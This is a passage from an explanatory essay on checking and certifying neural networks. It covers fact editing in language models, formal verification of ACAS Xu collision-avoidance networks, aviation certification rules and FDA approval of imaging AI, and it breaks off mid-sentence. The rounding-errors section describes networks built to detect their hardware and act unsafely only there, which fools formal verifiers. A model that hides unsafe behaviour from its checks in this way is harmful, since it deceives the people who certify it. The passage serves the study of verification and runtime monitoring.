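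Yang and colleagues found that even a corrected version of ROME succeeded on about 0.1% of questions after 1,000 successive edits. Fine-tuning averaged 40.5% across three models but preserved at most about a fifth of the unrelated answers. GRACE preserved all the unrelated answers but added almost none of the new facts. None of the tested methods could both add the new facts and preserve the old ones.

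The best methods of 2026 can handle many more edits. Two papers from that year test sequences of 10,000 edits. *BetaEdit* (2026) reports that most competing methods collapse beyond 5,000, while its own still works at 10,000. Its method limits each new edit to changes that have little effect on the keys of earlier edits. When the researchers added this limit to other methods, they also lasted for 10,000 edits without ruining the model. The researchers tracked the model's general ability with MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

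*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) reports that MEMIT, ROME's successor for editing many facts at once, and the newer AlphaEdit both fail after 2,000 successive edits. But the model still works if engineers apply all 10,000 edits in one batch. A company might therefore keep the original weights and reapply the whole list whenever it adds a correction, much as programmers rebuild a program from its source. It would then have to test all the corrections again.

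Other 2026 results depend heavily on the test:

- *ALOE* (2026) made up to 1,301 edits in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The edits succeeded 95.5% to 99.9% of the time and preserved at least 98.1% of unrelated answers. On the two Llama models, ROME and MEMIT collapsed.
- *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) let models write freely after 5,000 edits, and reports that its method generalised much better than earlier ones while limiting the damage.
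- *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) tested whether edited models could use new facts when following instructions. Its method's overall score on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 67.3% after 20 edits to 59.2% after 40.
- *Beyond Local Edits* (2026) found that methods scoring above 90% on standard tests had clear limitations on a broader test of what an edit disturbs.

So a model that shows little damage after 10,000 edits by one measure may show damage after 40 by another. All these results come from small open models, and the largest commercial models may behave differently. *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation* (2026) explains why long sequences of edits are difficult in principle. Protecting all earlier facts and general abilities would need a growing set of constraints, and loosening the constraints lets some of those facts or abilities deteriorate.

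### A weight edit and a code patch

A patch should produce the intended behaviour. The best edits do well on the question they target but much worse on the consequences of the new fact. When the greenhouse programmer changes 20 to 18, every part of the program that uses this number gets the new limit. A language model has no single entry for the Space Needle's location that all its other answers depend on. Engineers can add more edits to cover the consequences, but they have to think of each one first.

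Edits now preserve other behaviour reasonably well, at least in small numbers and on standard tests. Code patches can also have side effects, as Waymo's school-bus fault showed. But a programmer can trace which functions use the changed line, while ROME's formula alters the output for every key that overlaps at all with the edited direction. Whether a small alteration in one layer changes an answer depends on all the layers after it, and the only practical way to find out is to run the model.

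An engineer can see exactly what an edit changed by subtracting the old matrix from the new one, and can restore the old weights perfectly. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) even shows that ROME's rank-one change leaves a mark from which others can identify the edited layer and the type of fact. The formula also guarantees that the layer returns *v\** for *k\**. But *k\** is an average over 50 snippets, so a real sentence about the Space Needle will produce a slightly different key, which the guarantee doesn't cover. A reviewer with a complete list of changed weights therefore still has to test the model, whereas one who reads "18" in place of "20" knows what the greenhouse will do.

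Editing therefore saves retraining time more than checking time. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which edits models that fill in text in any order, found no steady deterioration as a single batch grew from 500 edits to 2,000. To show this, the researchers had to run tests at each batch size, covering general ability, fluency and facts that should have stayed the same.

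### Repairs without an edit

A company can often correct an outdated fact without changing the model's weights. It can store current facts as documents, retrieve the relevant one when a user asks a question, and add it to the model's input. It can also add an instruction. Cohen and colleagues found that placing a sentence beginning "Imagine that" before the question worked better than editing the weights with ROME, by 29 points on average for a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters. Adding a sentence also leaves the weights unchanged, whereas *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the performance of every editing method it compared on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct declined to some degree over a long sequence of edits. Retrieval is usually the better way to correct facts because anyone can read, date and delete a document.

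Retrieval leaves the old answer in the weights, so the model may still give it if the search misses the right document. The model may also give its old answer even when the document contradicts it. Jung, Lee and Lim (2026), in *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression*, deal with this by lowering the probability of the original answer while the model writes. An instruction also leaves the old answer in the weights, and works only while it stays in the input and the model follows it. Further training changes the weights, but it can leave traces of the old behaviour and cause regressions.

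None of this helps much with a fault like flattery, which no document can correct. Weight editing isn't ready to fix such faults either. The tests above concern facts, and *CrispEdit* (2026), which limits its edits to weight changes that barely affect a model's abilities, lists removing harmful output and changing a model's style as future work. Developers still mostly rely on instructions and retraining for these faults.

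## Proof and certification for an aircraft collision-avoidance network

An engineer who edits a language model still has to test it afterwards. For a small network, a computer can sometimes prove that the network meets a requirement for every input in a given range, including inputs nobody has tested. Since 2017, researchers have practised such proofs on a set of networks that approximate ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones.

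### A lookup table and its imitations

ACAS Xu compares a drone's position and movement with those of another aircraft, the intruder, and advises a turn if the two might collide. Its horizontal logic uses seven quantities: the distance to the intruder, the intruder's bearing and heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. It then issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right.

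The developers had a computer work out the expected cost of every advisory in every situation, rather than writing a rule for each one, and stored the results in five tables, one for each previous advisory. In flight, the system rounds its measurements to the nearest entry and picks the advisory with the lowest cost. Each table covers nearly 90 million situations and takes up 944 megabytes, according to *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026).

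*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) describes the original table as too large for the avionics of the time, and reports that neural networks trained to approximate it performed as well as the table in simulated encounters. The version that most researchers study consists of 45 small networks. Each has five inputs, six hidden layers of 50 units, five outputs and about 13,300 weights, and together they take up less than 3 megabytes.

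These networks were research prototypes. Boniol and colleagues state that the operational system uses certified tables, and they doubt that the networks could safely replace the tables. They compared five of the 45 networks with the tables, situation by situation. The networks agreed with the tables 92% to 99% of the time when the table gave "clear of conflict", but only 57% to 70% of the time when it called for a turn. This result could be consistent with the good simulation results if most of the disagreements are harmless, such as a weak turn in place of a strong one, but someone would have to establish that before putting the networks in an aircraft.

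No release therefore depended on a proof about these networks. They are useful because many researchers have tried to verify them, and those attempts show how much faster proofs have become and what a proof leaves unresolved.

### Searching for a counterexample

A property for formal verification consists of a region of inputs and a condition on the outputs. For ACAS Xu, the region might be all situations in which the intruder is close and directly ahead, and the condition might be that the network never outputs "clear of conflict". A program called a verifier then searches the region for an input that breaks the condition. If it finds one, an engineer can run the network on this counterexample and see the fault. If it shows that no such input exists, it has proved the property. It may also run out of time, and then the engineer learns very little.

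Take a network with one input and two units:

```
y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x),   for x between −1 and 1
```

Suppose *y* must never exceed 1.5. Testing a thousand values of *x* would support this without proving it. Interval bounds cover all the values at once. If *x* lies between −1 and 1, then max(0, *x*) lies between 0 and 1, and so does max(0, −*x*), so *y* is at most 2. This bound is correct but too weak to prove that *y* never exceeds 1.5. It is weak because it assumes both units can reach 1 together, which would require *x* to be 1 and −1 at the same time.

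The verifier can remove this error by splitting the problem into two cases:

- If *x* is zero or more, the first unit outputs *x* and the second outputs 0, so *y* equals *x* and is at most 1.
- If *x* is negative, the first unit outputs 0 and the second outputs −*x*, so *y* equals −*x* and is again at most 1.

The true maximum is 1, so the property holds.

Before the split, both units were undecided, meaning their inputs could be positive or negative within the region. Each undecided unit can double the number of cases, so a verifier that split on all 300 units of an ACAS Xu network could face 2^300 cases, or about 2 × 10^90. No computer could check that many, and verification research is largely about avoiding most of them.

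### Reluplex and the first proofs

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) presented the first method that could handle the ACAS Xu networks. Earlier tools could handle only 10 to 20 units in a single hidden layer. They also proved that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every such problem quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

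The result concerns the worst case, and a good method may still be fast enough on the networks that people want to check. Reluplex extends the simplex algorithm, a standard way of solving systems of linear inequalities:

1. It treats the input and output of each unit as separate variables and at first ignores the max operation that connects them.
2. It looks for values that satisfy all the linear equations and bounds.
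3. Where a unit's output doesn't match its input, it corrects one of the two. This may upset another equation, so it repeats the search.
4. If the same unit needs correcting five times, it splits the problem into two cases, one with the unit on and one with it off.
5. Along the way it tightens the bounds on each variable, which can decide further units without a split.

After splitting on about a tenth of the units, Reluplex had often decided all the others. The table shows some of the properties Katz and colleagues tested.

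| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cost of "clear of conflict" stays below a limit if the intruder is distant and much slower | 45 | Holds for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| Never "clear of conflict" with the intruder directly ahead (first of two versions) | 42 | Holds for all | 8 hours |
| "Strong right" if the intruder is near and approaching from the left | 1 | Holds | 5 hours |
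| No strong turn if the vertical separation is large | 1 | No answer | Timed out |
| "Clear of conflict" or "weak left" if the vertical separation is large and the last advisory was "weak left" | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |

The counterexample in the last row was a real fault, an input for which the network disagreed with the lookup table. Signs of the problem had already appeared in simulations, and the researchers planned to retrain the network. Confirming the fault took eleven hours, compared with weeks and months in the Waymo and ChatGPT cases. But the counterexample doesn't show which weights are responsible, and proofs about the old weights don't apply to the retrained network.

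Although these networks are unreadable, they are in one respect easier to verify than general programs. A general program can loop forever, and no algorithm can decide every property of every such program. These networks always finish after a fixed number of steps, and their units have a finite number of on-off combinations, so an exact search would always end, given enough time.

### From days to under two minutes

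Modern verifiers usually replace intervals with sloping lines. If the input *z* of an undecided unit lies between −1 and 1, then max(0, *z*) never rises above the line (*z* + 1)/2. Applying this to both units of the small network gives:

```
y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1
```

The *x* terms cancel because the lines express both units in terms of the same input, so the verifier gets the exact answer without splitting anything. This works less well in larger networks, because every undecided unit loosens the bounds a little and the looseness builds up from layer to layer until the bounds may prove nothing, as Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) explain in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*.

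The leading tools therefore combine bounds with splitting, in a procedure called branch and bound. The verifier first calculates bounds for the whole region and stops if they prove the property. If they don't, it runs the network on the input that seems most likely to violate the property, to check whether it is a real counterexample. If it isn't, the verifier splits on an undecided unit and repeats the procedure for each half, where the bounds are tighter.

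Much recent work tries to shorten this search. Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, first examined the cases most likely to contain a counterexample, which made verification up to 80 times faster on one set of image classifiers. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, made verification up to 1.9 times faster by saving combinations of units that the verifier had already ruled out and reusing them for later, narrower questions. But the saved combinations are guaranteed to be valid only for the same network, so an engineer can't reuse them after retraining it.

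An annual competition measures progress. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools. The ACAS Xu benchmark consists of 186 questions, each with a 116-second limit. Three tools answered all of them, each producing 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. Nine years earlier, Reluplex needed more than two days for one of the properties and failed on others. Part of the gain comes from graphics processors, which all three tools could use.

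The winner, α,β-CROWN, answered 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main part of the competition, and the runner-up, Vibecheck, answered 3,108. Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool, and the organisers recorded no incorrect results for it. AI can evidently help people build tools that check AI, which is one way the checking step could become shorter.

The verifiers also need checking. The organisers counted 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one for the winner. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network. A false proof is harder to detect, because the organisers usually don't know the right answer and depend on another tool to find a counterexample.

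The largest network in the competition was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million weights. The winner answered all 18 questions about it. That is a big advance on verifying the ACAS Xu networks, but GPT-2 XL, the language model in the fact-editing experiments, is over ten times larger than VGG16 and still tiny by current standards.

A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The competition also included two vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models and have fewer than 80,000 weights each. The winner answered only 61.5% of the 200 questions about them. A tool called ACT answered all 200, but it gave ten incorrect results on other benchmarks. On a set of image classifiers that the organisers had chosen to be difficult, the best tool answered 38 of 60 questions. The number of undecided units matters more than the number of weights,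 so proving a property over a small region in a large network can be easier than proving one over a wide region in a small network.

### Rounding errors

A verifier normally proves properties of a network assuming exact arithmetic, but computers round. In single precision, a common number format, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 gives 0, because the format can't represent 16,777,217. In double precision the answer is 1. The order of operations also matters, since subtracting first gives 1 in both formats. A graphics processor may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next.

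Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, exploited this difference by building networks that detect the number format or the order of operations and behave differently in a chosen environment. The verifier approves such a network because its exact version is safe, but the version that runs on the target hardware is not. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable.

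Rounding errors are a serious problem if someone may have tampered with the network. In an honestly trained network, they should matter mainly for inputs very close to the limit of a property. Avionics makers can also fix the processor, number format and order of operations to remove random variation in rounding, but the verifier would still have to model that exact arithmetic. Szász and colleagues suggest fixed-point numbers, whose rounding errors have a known bound, as a possible solution.

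Rounding also affects the verifier. Katz and colleagues used floating-point arithmetic in Reluplex for speed and added safeguards against accumulated errors, but acknowledged that the safeguards did not guarantee a correct result. In 2026 the competition's organisers tightened their rules because the rounding tolerance they had allowed could, in principle, make two contradictory answers both count as correct.

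### Properties that nobody can write down

Exact arithmetic does not help if the property itself is wrong. One of the Reluplex properties required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advisory when the intruder is distant and much slower. This property failed in 35 of the 36 networks. The researchers decided that the mistake was in the requirement and the behaviour was acceptable, because the networks tended strongly to repeat their previous advisory.

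Boniol and colleagues checked ten properties from the Reluplex work on the complete tables, and four failed for at least one table. Some of these failures may come from translating the properties, since two of the four originally concerned the advisories' scores, and the method used for the tables keeps only the chosen advisory. But each counterexample corresponded to a real entry in the certified tables. If a table violates a property in some situation, a proof that the network satisfies it there also shows that the network differs from the system it was meant to copy. A verifier can't determine whether the table or the property is right, so engineers have to decide.

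ACAS Xu is a favourable case for verification because its inputs are physical quantities such as distance and speed. A car's network receives pixels, and nobody has a formula for which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian. So researchers mostly verify a substitute, local robustness, which requires that small changes to a particular image don't change the network's answer. This is useful, but it doesn't show that the original answer was right or that the network will recognise a pedestrian in a new scene.

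Language is harder still. One benchmark in the competition includes a small classifier that should recognise when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human. Its designers generated rewordings of each question, turned them into lists of numbers, and drew the smallest box around those numbers. The verifier had to prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. The box may contain points that match no real sentence and leave out rewordings that nobody generated. The benchmark's two classifiers met even this rough requirement in only 418 of 1,080 cases. For a fault like ChatGPT's flattery, engineers don't even have a rough box. Brooks had expected the same difficulty in specifying ordinary programs.

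### Checking every entry instead

If engineers treat the ACAS Xu table as correct, it gives them a complete specification for the network. They could then round the network's inputs to the table's grid, run the network on every entry and compare its answers with the table's. In tests by Boniol and colleagues, a desktop computer took an average of 1.6 microseconds to run a network once. At that speed, checking the 90 million entries of one table would take about two and a half minutes. Rounding would give up one possible advantage of the networks, their ability to respond smoothly between the table's entries.

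Such a check would be complete. The networks would fail it because they disagree with the tables in so many of the situations that call for a turn. Their inaccuracy is therefore the main obstacle to using them as exact replacements, and anyone can measure it without understanding the weights.

Boniol and colleagues propose shrinking the tables differently, by converting each one into a binary decision diagram, a chain of yes-or-no questions in which identical branches share storage. The diagrams reproduce the advisory for every entry exactly and need 1.8 to 2.8 megabytes per table, against about 0.5 for the networks. They were also faster on average than the networks on every processor tested. However, they store only the final advisory, so unlike the tables they can't be used to combine the costs for several intruders.

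The diagrams become about 1.5 million lines of automatically generated C code. Even though it is code, a person could hardly find and follow a rule in it, which fits Søgaard's view that size is what makes a model unreadable. The researchers could still confirm that the code was correct by comparing it with every entry in the table. So an exact specification with a finite number of cases can help verification more than readable logic does.

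### What DO-178C asks of code

Certification of airborne software usually follows DO-178C, a standard published in 2011 by the American aviation body RTCA. It grades software by the harm a failure could cause, from level E (no effect on safety) to level A (catastrophic). Developers must supply more evidence at higher levels. Two of the standard's main requirements depend on the structure of the code.

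Traceability links every requirement to the code that implements it, and the code back to its requirements, so a reviewer should be able to learn why any line is there. Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests have exercised. At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level B, they must also produce both outcomes of every decision. At level A, they must show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself. Code that no test has reached may mean that a test or requirement is missing, or that the code shouldn't be in the program.

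The greenhouse rule meets both demands easily. The line `if temperature > 20` traces to the grower's request, and tests at 15 and 25 degrees produce both outcomes.

The program that runs an ACAS Xu network could meet them too, but this would prove very little. It is a short loop that multiplies, adds and replaces negative numbers with zero, and a single input exercises almost all of it. The network's behaviour comes from its 13,300 weights, none of which has its own requirement. If developers counted each unit's on and off states as the outcomes of a decision, a few well-chosen inputs might achieve full coverage while leaving nearly all of the 2^300 combinations of states untested.

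The lookup tables have a similar weakness, because a computer calculated their entries and nobody wrote a requirement for each one. Katz and colleagues mention that earlier certification work included testing the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. The aviation industry has therefore already accepted behaviour that came from optimisation rather than from a programmer. The tables do have the advantage that engineers can list every entry.

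### Rules for learned functions

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its proposed alternative "learning assurance". Its 2024 concept paper moves much of the scrutiny from the program to the data and the training. Developers define the conditions in which the system will operate and show that their data covers these conditions and is correctly labelled. They keep the test data separate from the training data, record how they trained and selected the model, and estimate how well it will perform on new inputs. They verify the model again after converting it for the aircraft's hardware, because the conversion can change its behaviour. The paper covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, and leaves more autonomous systems for later.

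The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE drafted a joint process standard, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. Developers would write requirements for the data and the model, so that a reviewer could trace a system requirement to a dataset instead of a line of code. The software that runs the model would still follow standards such as DO-178C. The standard was still a draft in 2025. In November of that year, EASA opened a consultation on its first detailed proposals for trustworthy AI in aviation.

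Tracing a requirement to a dataset is weaker evidence than tracing it to code. A reviewer can confirm that the data contains enough encounters with slow intruders, but nobody can trace how those examples shaped the weights, which is the problem Søgaard calls training-opacity. Developers therefore have to test or prove what the finished network does.

Formal verification could supply part of that evidence. EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace examined the idea in a 2023 report, *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance*. The 2026 competition included a set of networks for planning aircraft maintenance under Collins's name. Ladner and colleagues report that seven tools answered all 62 questions about them. For small networks with well-defined inputs, proof time no longer looks like a major obstacle. Choosing the right properties to prove and persuading a regulator that they are sufficient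 may take much longer.

### One failure in a billion hours

More testing can't simply replace the missing evidence. Aviation authorities aim to keep the probability of a failure that could destroy a large airliner to about one in a billion per flight hour or less. Drones and systems that only give advice may have less demanding targets. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that no practical amount of testing could show that a failure rate is that low.

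By the 3/*r* bound that applied to Tesla's test miles, testing would have to run for three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single system. A thousand copies running day and night would still need 340 years. Simulation can run faster than real time, but the result depends on how closely the simulated encounters resemble real ones. If the 1.5 million simulated encounters had all gone well, they would show only that the system fails in fewer than about two encounters in a million.

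Butler and Finelli were writing about ordinary software, so this limit is not a consequence of opacity. They also rejected running several separately written programs and multiplying their failure rates. This works only if the programs fail independently, and showing that they do would also take an impractical amount of testing. DO-178C avoids the problem by relying on careful, documented work to make serious errors unlikely, rather than asking developers to measure a failure rate for software. With a neural network, developers lose part of the evidence from that work, and they can't run enough tests to make up for it. This is a stronger reason to expect delays from opacity than anything in the Tesla or Waymo cases, where regulators mostly wanted to see how the cars behaved.

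### A monitor that can overrule the network

Developers can reduce what they have to prove by letting a simpler program overrule the network. The network proposes each command, and a monitor checks whether the command would keep the aircraft within a safe limit, such as a minimum distance from the ground. If it would not, a simple fallback takes control. This check works without an explanation of why the network made a mistake. The F-16 fighter has a similar system for human pilots. It predicts whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground and pulls up if the pilot doesn't react, whatever the reason for the pilot's mistake.

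Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours, and that the monitor and its fallback fail to handle one such error in a million. If the failures are independent, an accident happens about once in a billion hours. The developers could support the first figure with 3,000 hours of testing without a dangerous error. They could support the second with three million successful simulated trials, or with a proof, because the monitor and fallback are short programs with readable logic. Without the monitor, they would need three billion hours of testing.

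The monitor's independence from the network is hard to guarantee. If the two share a faulty sensor, both may miss the same intruder. The monitor must also switch to the fallback early enough for it to work, so a cautious design may often interrupt the network when nothing is wrong. Some aircraft have no simple safe action to fall back on. For example, a drone between two converging aircraft can't become safe just by holding its course, although one over an empty field may be able to land.

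For the ACAS Xu networks, researchers have proposed a "safety net" that stores parts of the original table and uses them wherever the network is unreliable. Boniol and colleagues cite an estimate that this would raise the memory for each table from about 0.5 megabytes to at least 65, more than 20 times the size of the exact decision diagram. Needing that much memory removes most of the reason for using a network.

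A collision-avoidance system already monitors whatever is flying the drone. A manufacturer could let a neural network plan the route and keep using the certified tables to avoid other aircraft, so that most of the network's mistakes would only cause a detour.

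## Approval of neural networks in medical imaging

By 2025, while aviation bodies were still drafting rules for learned functions, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than a thousand medical devices that use AI. Most analyse images, for example to mark a suspected tumour on a mammogram or to move a scan with signs of a brain haemorrhage to the top of a radiologist's queue. Many rely on neural networks whose weights are as unreadable as those of Tesla's driving network, so the FDA's decisions are the best evidence against the claim that opacity prevents certification.

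### More than 1,600 authorised devices

The FDA publishes a list of AI-enabled devices that companies may sell in the United States. The update of 4 September 2026 contains 1,614 entries, up from 1,451 at the end of 2025, according to the software company IntuitionLabs. Radiology accounted for 1,104 (76%) of the 1,451. GigHz's *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026), a press release about a peer-reviewed analysis of the list, gives an average of 1.8 authorisations a year from 1995 to 2014 and 264 a year from 2023 to 2025.

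The list doesn't show how many of the devices use neural networks. The FDA compiles it by searching public summaries of its decisions for AI-related terms, which also cover simpler statistical methods. An entry may be a whole scanner in which a network only removes noise from the image. But neural networks are now the standard method for analysing images, so most recent radiology devices probably use them.

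Nearly all the devices reached the market through the 510(k) procedure, named after a section of American device law. The manufacturer has to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already on the market, known as the predicate. It doesn't have to test the product on patients in a new study. A device without a predicate can take the De Novo route, where the manufacturer has to show that the device itself is safe and effective. Later products can then use it as their predicate.

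Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, objects that clearing a device as equivalent to an earlier one, its predicate, lets gaps in the evidence pass from one device to the next. Suppose each new device may have a haemorrhage detection rate 2 percentage points below its predicate's and still count as equivalent. The sixth device in the chain could then have a rate 10 points below the first's, unless reviewers also hold it to a fixed minimum.

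FDA reviews are fairly quick. Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* covers 86 authorisations and gives median review times of 29 and 170.5 days for different routes. The shorter time is presumably for the Special 510(k), a faster procedure for manufacturers that modify their own cleared devices. A De Novo review can take more than a year. These times don't include the months a company may need to collect its evidence. The longer median is less than a third of the 18 months that the Dutch authority spent on Tesla's system.

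### Testing a narrow task

The FDA relies mainly on evidence about how a device behaves in a limited role. It doesn't ask the manufacturer to explain what each weight does, whereas aviation's software standard requires developers to trace every requirement to code.

The manufacturer first states an intended use, such as "flags suspected collapsed lungs on frontal chest X-rays of adults, for review by a radiologist". This excludes children, other diseases and other kinds of scan, and limits the network to two possible answers. The manufacturer then runs the finished network on images of patients who were not in the training data and compares its answers with expert diagnoses. Two numbers summarise the result: sensitivity, the share of patients with the condition whom the network flags, and specificity, the share of patients without it whom the network does not flag.

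A few hundred patients can be enough to measure these numbers. If a network flags 180 of 200 collapsed lungs, its sensitivity is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 86% to 94%:

```
0.90 ± 1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10 / 200) = 0.90 ± 0.042
```

A device that assists a radiologist can miss one case in ten and still be useful. An error rate that high is easy to measure, unlike the rate of one failure in a billion hours expected of an airliner. This is probably the main reason testing can replace readable logic in medical imaging. But the measured error rate applies only to patients and scanners like those in the test, and nobody can tell from the weights how the network will perform at a hospital with different equipment.

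The radiologist who reviews the result provides some protection, much like the monitor that can overrule a network in an aircraft. But unlike a well-designed monitor, a radiologist who sees the network's answer first is not independent of it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of studies on AI-assisted diagnosis, reports that readers became much less accurate when the AI's suggestions were wrong, and that bad advice misled even physicians with training in AI. In one before-and-after study, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies performed without AI before their clinics adopted it, and in 22.4% of those performed without AI afterwards. Sánchez cautions that the evidence of harm comes from small or non-randomised studies.

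The FDA has also accepted a network that works without a specialist's review. In a trial with 900 people with diabetes, the system detected eye damage with 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity, which met the targets set with the FDA in advance.

According to AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*, the radiology company Harrison.ai complained in a petition to the FDA that manufacturers often offer American hospitals only part of a product, limited to certain types of scan and narrowly defined tasks. The FDA's requirements may therefore delay broad products more than the number of authorised devices suggests.

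### Approving updates in advance

A retrained network is a modified device, and a significant modification normally needs a new 510(k) application. A company could not retrain every three months if each review took 170 days. The FDA therefore lets manufacturers include a predetermined change control plan in the original application, describing the planned changes, how they will be developed and tested, and their risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can release updates that follow it without applying again.

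For the collapsed-lung detector, such a plan might work like this:

1. The company adds X-rays from a new brand of scanner to its training data and retrains the network.
2. It runs the new version on a test set that its training team has never seen.
3. It compares the results with limits in the plan, such as a sensitivity of at least 90% overall and no drop of more than 2 points in any age group.
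4. It releases the version if it passes, and otherwise keeps the old one.

The plan could not allow the company to add pneumonia, because that would change the intended use.

These plans suit neural networks because reviewers can judge the test without comparing two sets of weights. They shorten the wait for the regulator, but the company must still do its own testing. The test also needs protection against repeated attempts. Suppose a retrained network that is too weak has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If a company tries twenty such networks and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰).

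The FDA recommended these plans when it rejected Harrison.ai's request to exempt some radiology software from 510(k) review. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the FDA argued a manufacturer with one clearance may still lack experience with the processes used to develop the cleared device.

### Recalls and missing clinical studies

Quick approval is less impressive if the approved devices are faulty. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 authorised devices with the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them (6.3%), some more than once, for a total of 182 recalls. Of these, 109 involved diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate an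 earlier study reported for all 510(k) devices. Such early recalls suggest that the review missed faults that more testing might have caught.

The researchers also compared devices with and without published clinical validation, meaning either a study of past patient data or a new trial. After adjusting for manufacturer type, year and medical specialty, they found that devices without validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Devices from companies listed on a stock exchange also had 5.9 times the odds. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early, but their devices may also be more widely used, which gives people more chances to notice a fault.

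The link with clinical evidence looks weaker in a later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which followed 903 devices up to August 2024.

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

The raw recall rate was three times as high without a study as with one. Most of the difference disappeared when the researchers took other features into account. For a typical radiology device with no reported safety problems, they estimated a 4.9% risk of recall in the first year without a study and 3.7% with one, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped widely.

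Product type made a larger difference. Manufacturers recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware, but only 2.1% of standalone software. Among recalled devices, the most commonly reported problems concerned how people used them. Many recalls may therefore have had little to do with a network's weights. But a hospital has to notice a fault before anyone can recall the device, and hospitals may not notice for years that a network misses slightly too many tumours.

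Lunde looked for stronger evidence and found that, of 1,357 devices authorised by December 2025, only 34 had links to registered prospective trials, which follow patients forward in time, and only 3 had been studied for outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. The FDA can approve unreadable networks quickly partly because it requires so little clinical evidence. Stricter approval would take longer because it would require more studies of patients, which would be needed even if the weights were readable.

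### The MASAI trial

The Swedish MASAI trial shows how long such a study can take. It tested Transpara, a convolutional neural network (a type designed for images), in the national breast-screening programme, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the AI group, Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked images to help the radiologists.

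*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström et al., 2026) reports the main result for 105,934 women randomly assigned to AI-supported or standard reading. The primary endpoint was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next scheduled screening. A higher rate with AI support would suggest that readers were missing dangerous tumours. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI-supported method if they could rule out a rate more than 20% higher than under standard reading.

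| Outcome | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Cancers found at screening per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of the two interval-cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is just below the limit of 1.20, so the method passed. The trial did not prove that AI reduces interval cancers, since the confidence interval includes 1. Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. Sánchez points out that none of the trial's analyses measured overdiagnosis (the detection of tumours that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer. Some of the additional cancers found at screening may be overdiagnosed.

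Women joined the trial between 12 April 2021 and 7 December 2022. The Lancet published the main result in January 2026, four years and nine months after the trial began. Enrolment took 20 months, waiting for interval cancers among the last participants took up to two years, and analysis and publication took the remaining year or so.

The researchers evaluated Transpara by comparing what happened to the women, so they did not need to know why it gave a mammogram a score of 10. Doctors have long accepted drugs on similar evidence without fully understanding how the drugs work.

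### Whether readable code would have needed a shorter trial

Interval cancers are rare, and this determined the size of the trial. With about 53,000 women in each group, the published rates correspond to roughly 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. The uncertainty in the ratio depends almost entirely on these two counts:

```
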